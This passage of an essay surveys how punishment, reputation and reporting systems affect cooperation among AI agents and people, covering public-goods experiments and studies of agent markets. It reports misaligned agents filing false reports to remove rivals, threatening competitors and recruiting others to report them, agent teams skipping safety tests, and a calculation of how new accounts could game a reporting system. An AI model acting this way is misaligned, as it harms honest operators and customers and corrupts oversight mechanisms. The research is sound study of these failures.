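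Groups that mixed models provide a cleaner test, because they could talk both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, every mixture cooperated in 99% to 100% of rounds. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixtures that included Qwen and barely changed in the one that didn't. In unmanaged groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, these two were giving almost nothing by the last round. Four copies of Claude could keep a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. Enforcement therefore mattered most when a group had more than one likely free-rider. However, managers could reward as well as punish, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

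Qwen agents cooperated much more often under a Claude, Grok or GPT-4o manager (91% to 95% of rounds) than under a Qwen manager. Agents broke slightly more promises when they could not tell who had punished them or why. GPT-4o, for example, broke none when everyone could see the punishments and 2.4% when the punishments were anonymous.

Elections took place every five rounds but rarely replaced the managers. Groups of identical models never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 out of 48. The challengers split the opposing votes.

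These percentages count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives one token counts the same as one that gives 20. They also come from only five games per version. Gemini cooperated in 96% of rounds in one set of games without managers or talk, and in 55.5% in another set that appears to have had the same rules. Because results can vary this much, a drop of 9 points is not convincing by itself, though five drops in the same direction are harder to dismiss.

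### Losing partners

The strongest positive result comes from RepuNet, a system in which agents could refuse to deal with one another. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested it on groups of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, some told to be selfish and some to be public-spirited. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in a sentence, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents. The table shows how often agents cooperated at the end of three games.

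| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Keeping investment agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off low-scoring agents. Gossip made little difference, possibly because most of it was positive (about 90% in the energy game). By contrast, people in the gossip experiment described earlier wrote mostly about low contributors.

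Agents may have cooperated to keep their partners, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The system also had every agent write an assessment of its own reputation, which regularly reminded it that others were judging it. Ren and colleagues did not test a version with scores in which agents could not cut ties. That version would show how much of the improvement came from the threat of exclusion.

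An agent can avoid exclusion by behaving well only if the others exclude agents for behaving badly. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of 9 to 25 agents vote each round on which member to remove. No agent had done anything wrong, and none gained by protecting members of its own model family. When agents could see which family each member belonged to, they split into camps by family. They still split by label when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, but stopped when the researchers hid the labels. If agents in a market voted by label, an honest agent from an unpopular family could lose its place as easily as a dishonest one.

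### Agents that learn from penalties

The second route changes the model itself. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually learns to repeat those that earn the most. Their agents were small neural networks that started with no knowledge of the game. Five of them played 2,000 series of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating the other. Depending on the version, after each round they could punish their partner, an agent in another pair, or either one.

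An agent that punished another lost 10 units, and its target lost 3. In one version, an agent that punished a cheat got 7 units back, a net loss of 3. The agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed. Letting them choose partners by reputation did not help. In the other version, the punisher got 12 units back, a net gain of 2, and cooperation emerged under every arrangement.

This is second-order free-riding, and paying the punishers solved it. The offender lost only 3 units, so a fine of that size could not have covered the punisher's 12-unit reward. A real market would need larger fines or another source of money. Villages that let a guard keep a third of each fine avoided this problem because the reward came out of the fine.

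The agents also learned slowly. When they could punish only their own partners, they at first punished cooperators as well as cheats, and cheating remained common for about 350 series, or 3,500 rounds. Cooperation then rose quickly, and punishment became rarer because there were fewer cheats. Agents that judged other pairs ended up cooperating more, but they kept punishing some cooperators, so the group earned less in total.

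The pricing programs that stopped colluding when researchers penalised them changed through reinforcement learning. Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models, but none of the language-model experiments in this section trained the models on the fines they received. A fine in a market doesn't change a model's weights unless someone collects the results and uses them for training.

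### Changing what the agents are told

Operators can respond faster than that, since they can rewrite an agent's instructions in minutes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a rewrite can achieve, without imposing any sanctions. It followed up an experiment in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically or safely.

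In the main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

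With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught about 16 fewer of the test's 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse in teams.

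Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, so they noticed fewer failures. They were also less likely to fix the failures they noticed. In the sepsis task, these differences accounted for about 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who each leave an emergency for others to handle. It resembles second-order free-riding, but the agents had no private gain to protect and mostly kept to their assigned part of the work.

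Telling the manager to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average, or seven more patients out of 28. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Neither having agents review one another's work nor telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible reliably helped. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task. All the models came from one company.

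The safety lead faced no penalty for failing, so the improvement came from a clear assignment and the authority to act on it. If a hospital fined the team's operator for missed cases, the operator would have a reason to name a safety lead, whereas fining all nine agents would not settle which of them should have run the test.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) automates this kind of rewriting. It develops written rules for two competing teams, one of three cooperators and one of three free-riders, in a game where agents can punish one another. The method keeps whichever rules score best, much as an operator might with an agent's instructions, though a real operator would measure results in money.

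### Why the results conflict

Differences in the prompts may explain much of the disagreement. An agent told to maximise its earnings has a reason to avoid a fine, while one without a goal may not try to keep its tokens. Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximise earnings, and enforcement seemed to help. Teo's main punishment test left that instruction out, and punishment did not help. The two experiments also used different models and differed in whether agents could talk, so the instruction may not be the reason. Nobody has yet run the same punishment game with and without the instruction.

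Differences between models don't follow a steady trend from older to newer. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of ways to sustain cooperation, cites a finding that earlier language models were much more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ren and colleagues cite other work in which agents defected permanently after a single betrayal. Most of the models named in the punishment games date from 2024 or 2025, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested newer ones only without penalties, so there is little evidence on how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to being fined.

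What agents remembered also varied, and so did the fate of those that others rejected.

| Experiment | Route | What carried over between rounds | What happened to rejected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Reading | The last five rounds, but not names | No exclusion |
| Teo | Reading | Past contributions and earnings | No exclusion |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Reading | The whole game, including messages | Managers could lose office |
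| Ren and colleagues | Reading | Memories and reputation scores | They lost partners but kept their names |
| Del Giudice and colleagues | None; nobody had misbehaved | Messages from other agents | They left for good |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Training | Everything the networks had learned | Others chose them less often |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Operator, without a sanction | Work on one project | No exclusion |

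None of these experiments let a rejected agent return under a new name. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), which repeats the gossip-and-exclusion experiment with language models, excludes agents for one round at a time. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer by asking simulated sellers with ruined reputations whether they would reset their identity and start again with a clean record. The question mentions no downside to resetting, and the sellers only say what they would do.

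RepuNet would be a good place to test whether an agent that cheated could find new partners by coming back under a new name. All 20 agents began with no scores and no contacts and still found partners, so the returning cheat probably could too.

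## Mistaken, vengeful and false sanctions

A sanction deters cheating only if honest parties can expect to escape it. Let *p* be the chance that a group punishes a cheat, and *e* the chance that it punishes someone who kept the rules. Staying honest lowers a party's risk only from *p* to *e*, so cheating stops paying when

(*p* − *e*) × *L* > *G*,

where *L* is the loss from the sanction and *G* the gain from cheating. In the four-player game, *G* is 12 tokens. The table assumes that the group punishes free-riders half the time.

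| Chance of punishing a contributor | Penalty that cancels the gain from free-riding | Average loss to a contributor, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% | 48 | 12 |
| 50% | No penalty is enough | – |

In the third row, a contributor in a fully cooperating group earns 32 tokens and loses an average of 12 to wrongful penalties. That leaves him with 20, the same amount he would have had if nobody had contributed.

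Contributors can be punished by mistake, or deliberately punished for cooperating. Where punishment starts with a complaint, a rival can also accuse them falsely. Retaliation against punishers discourages people from punishing free-riders, which lowers *p*.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. They ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups kept the same members for ten rounds with punishment, at the usual one-for-three ratio, and ten without. The table shows average contributions, out of 20, in six of the cities.

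| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Students punished free-riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere, but how often they punished cooperators varied much more. Contributions were lowest in the cities where students punished cooperators most.

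Revenge probably explains some of this punishment of cooperators. Students who had been punished in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but they may have guessed that it was the high contributors. This pattern was clear in seven cities and weak or absent in the rest, so other motives must matter too. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players wanted to come out ahead of the others, and that some resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

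Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. This correlation comes from sixteen groups of students and cannot establish that weak courts cause antisocial punishment, but it is evidence against the idea that private punishment works best where courts work badly.

Antisocial punishment also depends on the structure of the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, tested 116 students in Valencia on two versions of a game whose instructions differed by one line. In the standard version, antisocial punishment was common and punishing did little good. In the other, the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received from the pot, antisocial punishment was rare, and punishment increased earnings substantially. A low contributor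 in that version cannot benefit from the others' larger contributions. A chain of AI agents in which one bad step ruins the whole job resembles this version more than the standard one.

### Hitting back at punishers

In most laboratory games, players cannot find out who punished them. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those players in return. The table covers groups that stayed together for ten rounds. The last row comes from a separate session with only 12 students.

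| What players could do | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute only | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Punish and hit back | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Punish, with no chance to hit back | 14.8 | 12.5 |

Players retaliated against 30% of punishments, usually with at least as many points as they had received. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, so a 30% chance of equal retaliation added an expected 0.9 tokens to the punisher's cost, nearly doubling it. Players punished less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though there was more free-riding. Punishment was also less effective, as only 30% of punished players gave more in the next round, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups.

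In six of the ten rounds, the groups in the second row earned less than they did without punishment. Groups that a computer reshuffled after each round earned less in nine of the ten. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), likewise reports that cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down and earnings fell below those in games without punishment.

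*Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) tested whether people retaliate less when they have to discuss it first. The 336 students, in York, played either alone or in teams of three that chatted for a minute before each decision. Teams behaved much like individuals. In both cases, adding punishment and counter-punishment raised contributions by too little to rule out chance.

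Punishers lost an average of 1.9 points to retaliation if they had punished a low contributor and 2.6 if they had punished someone else, a difference that could be chance. Enforcing the norm therefore spared punishers little or no retaliation. Judging by the teams' chat logs, anger seems to have driven the retaliation more than any plan to deter future punishment.

A market can protect people who report misconduct from such retaliation by keeping their names secret. Secrecy also protects those who lie.

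### Unpredictable penalties and harmful rules

Punishment can do damage even when everyone punishes the person they meant to. In *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022), 320 people played online for 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player had 10 units a round, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group put in the pot and shared it equally. In the control version, each unit spent on punishing took exactly three from the target. In the noisiest version, it took a random amount between zero and six, averaging three.

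| | Fixed penalty | Most unpredictable penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Share of players contributing 8 units or more | 62% | 31% |
| Chance that a player punished someone in a round | 35% | 53% |
| Average spending on antisocial punishment | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Earnings fell by 45%. A player would have earned 10 units a round if nobody had contributed or punished. Even the control groups earned barely more than that, and the noisiest groups earned only slightly more than half of it.

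Salahshour and colleagues suggest that people who received an unexpectedly heavy penalty felt unfairly treated and lashed out, though the experiment was not designed to test that. The noise changed the severity of penalties but not who received them. They cite an earlier experiment with similar results, in which players had inaccurate information about what others had done. That situation is closer to a market that bans the wrong agent.

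*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which contributing to a shared pot was wasteful. Each unit in the pot returned 0.2 units to each of four players, so the group lost a fifth of what it contributed. Players contributed 0.7 units a round when they could not punish and 3.4 when they could, and each ended the game 10.8 units poorer as a result. High contributors did most of the punishing. When the researchers showed the rules to 115 other people, more than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group.

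The players had successfully enforced a norm, but it was the wrong one for that game. Agents selling the same service could likewise punish any seller that undercut the usual price, which would keep the norm in place but make customers pay more.

### False reports among AI agents

Markets often have to rely on someone to report misconduct, and a seller's competitor may be best placed to do it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied how AI agents use the power to report misconduct in three simulated settings.

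| Setting | What each agent does | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Posts advertisements for a product, alongside 15 to 63 rivals | Votes from 64 simulated users |
| Chatbots | Answers the same request as a randomly chosen rival | A point if more of five simulated users prefer its answer |
| Fishing | Takes up to 100 fish a round from a lake it shares with 3 to 19 others | The fish it catches |

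Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. The agents received rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards, and could anonymously report any agent for breaking them. If the platform removed an agent, it earned nothing from then on.

Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned, meaning disposed to behave badly. Ye and Steinhardt made agents misaligned in four ways. They trained some on harmful advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting. Others had ordinary training but were told to win at all costs. A third kind also received a hint that they could use the enforcement system to get rid of rivals, and a fourth kind were also told outright to file false reports.

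At first, the platform removed any agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad advice and code filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did, although nobody had suggested it. The platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One misaligned agent wrote in its reasoning that another agent was selling a competing product and that it is "always good to eliminate competition". A few misaligned agents also sent private messages threatening rivals or asking other agents to report them.

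In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent mostly told the truth. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that an advertiser gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, whereas a fisher gains most when whoever is emptying the lake is removed. But the agents instructed to win at all costs reported almost everyone, and few agents were left after three rounds.

A second family of models gave similar results, and more training on bad data produced more false reports. The exact rates are less certain, because the AI judge that decided which agents had broken the rules missed 20% to 24% of the rule-breakers that a stronger judge found. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore probably true.

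### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared this first mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others.

| Mechanism | What the platform does with a report | What a false report costs the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | Nothing |
| Checked | Has a small AI model check the target's recent actions, and removes the target if the model confirms the report | Nothing |
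| Backfire | Makes the same check | Its place on the platform |
| RepVote | Makes the check only when reports from sufficiently reliable agents add up | Some influence |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | Much more influence each time |

RepVote gives each agent a reliability score. If the checker has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*,

score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

An agent that has not yet reported anyone has a score of 2/3. When an agent files a report, the platform adds that agent's score to the target's running total, and checks the target once the total reaches 2/3. An agent's first report is therefore enough to trigger a check.

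EscRepVote uses the same formula but counts the first false report three times, the second six times and the third nine times:

score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

The next table starts with an agent that has filed no true reports. The last two columns show how many true reports it would then need to get back to 2/3.

| False reports | Score in RepVote | Score in EscRepVote | True reports needed, RepVote | True reports needed, EscRepVote |
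|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

In RepVote, an agent can file one false report for every two true ones indefinitely without its score falling below 2/3. This means 100 out of 300 reports could be false, compared with only nine in EscRepVote. A liar whose score has dropped to 0.33 can still trigger a check by reporting the same target twice, or by finding another accuser with the same score.

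Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing everyone else. Higher scores are better, and removing agents at random would score 1.

| Setting and type of misaligned agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, trained on bad data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
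| Marketing, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to lie | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained on bad data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to lie | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
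| Fishing, trained on bad data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to lie | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first in four of the 12 rows and second in seven. Its heaviest loss to Backfire was 1.83 to 6.83, among chatbots instructed to lie. Agents that constantly file false reports soon become easy to identify, and Backfire then removes them, while EscRepVote only ignores their reports.

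Backfire also had the worst result of the four more careful mechanisms, at 0.72 among chatbots trained on bad data. Good agents sometimes lost their places because they filed a wrong report or because the checker wrongly rejected a correct one. Backfire is the better choice for a platform that knows it faces crude, persistent liars, but EscRepVote is safer if the platform does not know what it faces.

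Small differences in the table mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four simulations per setting instead of eight, its score in the first row rose from 2.76 to 3.40, and its score among chatbots told to win fell from 3.93 to 3.13. They did not test agents that try to fool the checker itself, for instance through the posts they write.

### How a new name clears an accuser's record

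Removed agents stayed out for the rest of each simulation, and no newcomers arrived. Ye and Steinhardt leave changing populations to future work, so their results don't show how well these mechanisms would work if removed agents could re-enter.

The reliability score would suffer in the same way as a seller's rating. An agent with three false reports has a score of 0.10 in EscRepVote, but its operator can open a new account and start again at 0.67. Each new name then buys one more check of a rival. Suppose the checker wrongly confirms 5% of false reports. An operator that files one false report from each of 20 new accounts has a 64% chance of getting an honest rival removed. At 30 cents an account, that costs 6 dollars. (The calculation assumes that the checker's errors are independent. If it looked at the same actions each time, it might keep giving the same answer.)

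As a form of dues for accusers, the platform could start newcomers at 1/3, so that a newcomer's report would count only if someone else supported it. An honest newcomer cheated in its first deal would struggle to get its report counted, and an operator with two new accounts could use one to support the other's accusation.

Charging for complaints avoids some of this, because accusers must pay the fee whatever name they use. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market of 18 agents in which filing a complaint costs 1 unit. If the adjudicator finds the accused guilty, the accused pays 5 units and the victim receives 3. If the complaint is false or invalid, the accuser pays another 2 units.

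If the market keeps the filing fee either way, an accuser gains 2 units by winning and loses 3 by losing. Complaining is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 60%. That discourages most lies, but it also discourages a real victim with a 50% chance of proving the case. An accuser that expects to take over a rival's customers may gain far more. If removing the rival were worth 100 units, a false complaint would be worthwhile even with a 5% chance of success.

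### Appeal, proportion and reversal

Every mechanism in the previous table led to wrongful removals, and none gave the removed agent a chance to object. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that societies of agents do not simply need more punishment. It distinguishes sanctions from the institutions that make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. It also warns of punishment cascades, in which one penalty sets off another, and of failures to repair cooperation afterwards. These are proposals for research, and the human experiments suggest they are worth testing, since people retaliated against punishers and behaved worse when penalties were unpredictable.

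On the data market, an interpretable sanction would identify the order the agent had failed to deliver. An honest operator could then check the delivery record and either fix the fault or dispute the charge. The operator could do neither if the notice mentioned only a breach of the rules.

Setting a proportionate penalty is harder, because a mild one does less harm when it is mistaken but also deters less. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporarily suspending an agent, or limiting how often it may act, when the evidence is ambiguous. If an agent earns 20 dollars a day, suspending it for one day would hardly deter a 300-dollar fraud. But the market could suspend it for a day while someone investigates, and take a 600-dollar deposit only if the investigation confirms the fraud. The suspension protects customers, and if the agent is innocent, its operator loses 20 dollars.

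Appeals can correct many wrongful removals, but they also let some cheats back in. Suppose a market removes 100 agents, 20 of them wrongly, and all 100 appeal to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. The reviewer readmits 18 of the 20 honest agents and 8 of the 80 cheats. The review needs new evidence or a different judge, because the same AI model would probably make the same mistake if shown the same record.

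A sanction can be reversed only if something is left to restore. A market can reactivate a suspended credential in seconds, but if it has deleted the agent's ratings, or the operator has deleted the agent's memory, the agent returns from a successful appeal as an unknown newcomer. Even if the sanction is fully reversed after ten days, an operator that earns 20 dollars a day loses 200 dollars unless the market or the false accuser compensates it.

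Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, lists seven principles for such institutions, including accountable authority, and criticism and correction. He proposes experiments that put matched populations of agents under different institutions. One could run the same agents on two platforms, one with appeals and one without, and count how many honest agents each platform lost over a few hundred rounds.

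An appeal will not help if the rule itself is harmful, because the reviewer will correctly find that the agent broke it. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that humans should have a say in the values built into these institutions for as long as they bear the consequences. In the example of agents that punish price-cutting, those humans would include the customers.

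### Who loses when a market bans the wrong agent

If an operator can replace a banned agent within minutes, a ban may be harmless, whether or not it was deserved. When a name is worth 5,000 dollars and its owner cannot replace it, a ban deters large frauds, but each mistaken ban costs an honest operator 5,000 dollars. Making bans harder to escape therefore makes it more important to ban the right party.

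Honest operators will often lose more from a sanction than cheats will. An operator that plans to stay in the market has reason to spend years building a good reputation, while one that plans to cheat and leave has little reason to build more than it needs. A false accuser will also tend to target successful rivals, since removing an unsuccessful one would win it few customers.

Customers also bear part of the loss. Some will be waiting for work that the banned agent had half finished. Others may have relied on its memory of their needs, which a replacement will lack unless the operator kept a copy. All of them lose the agent's track record, which had helped them choose, and if enough honest sellers go, the remaining sellers can charge more.

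A market could reasonably stop one instance of an agent after a single credible report, because the operator can put another copy to work while someone investigates. But barring the operator could end a business, so the market should first hear the operator's side and find out who made the report and what they stood to gain.
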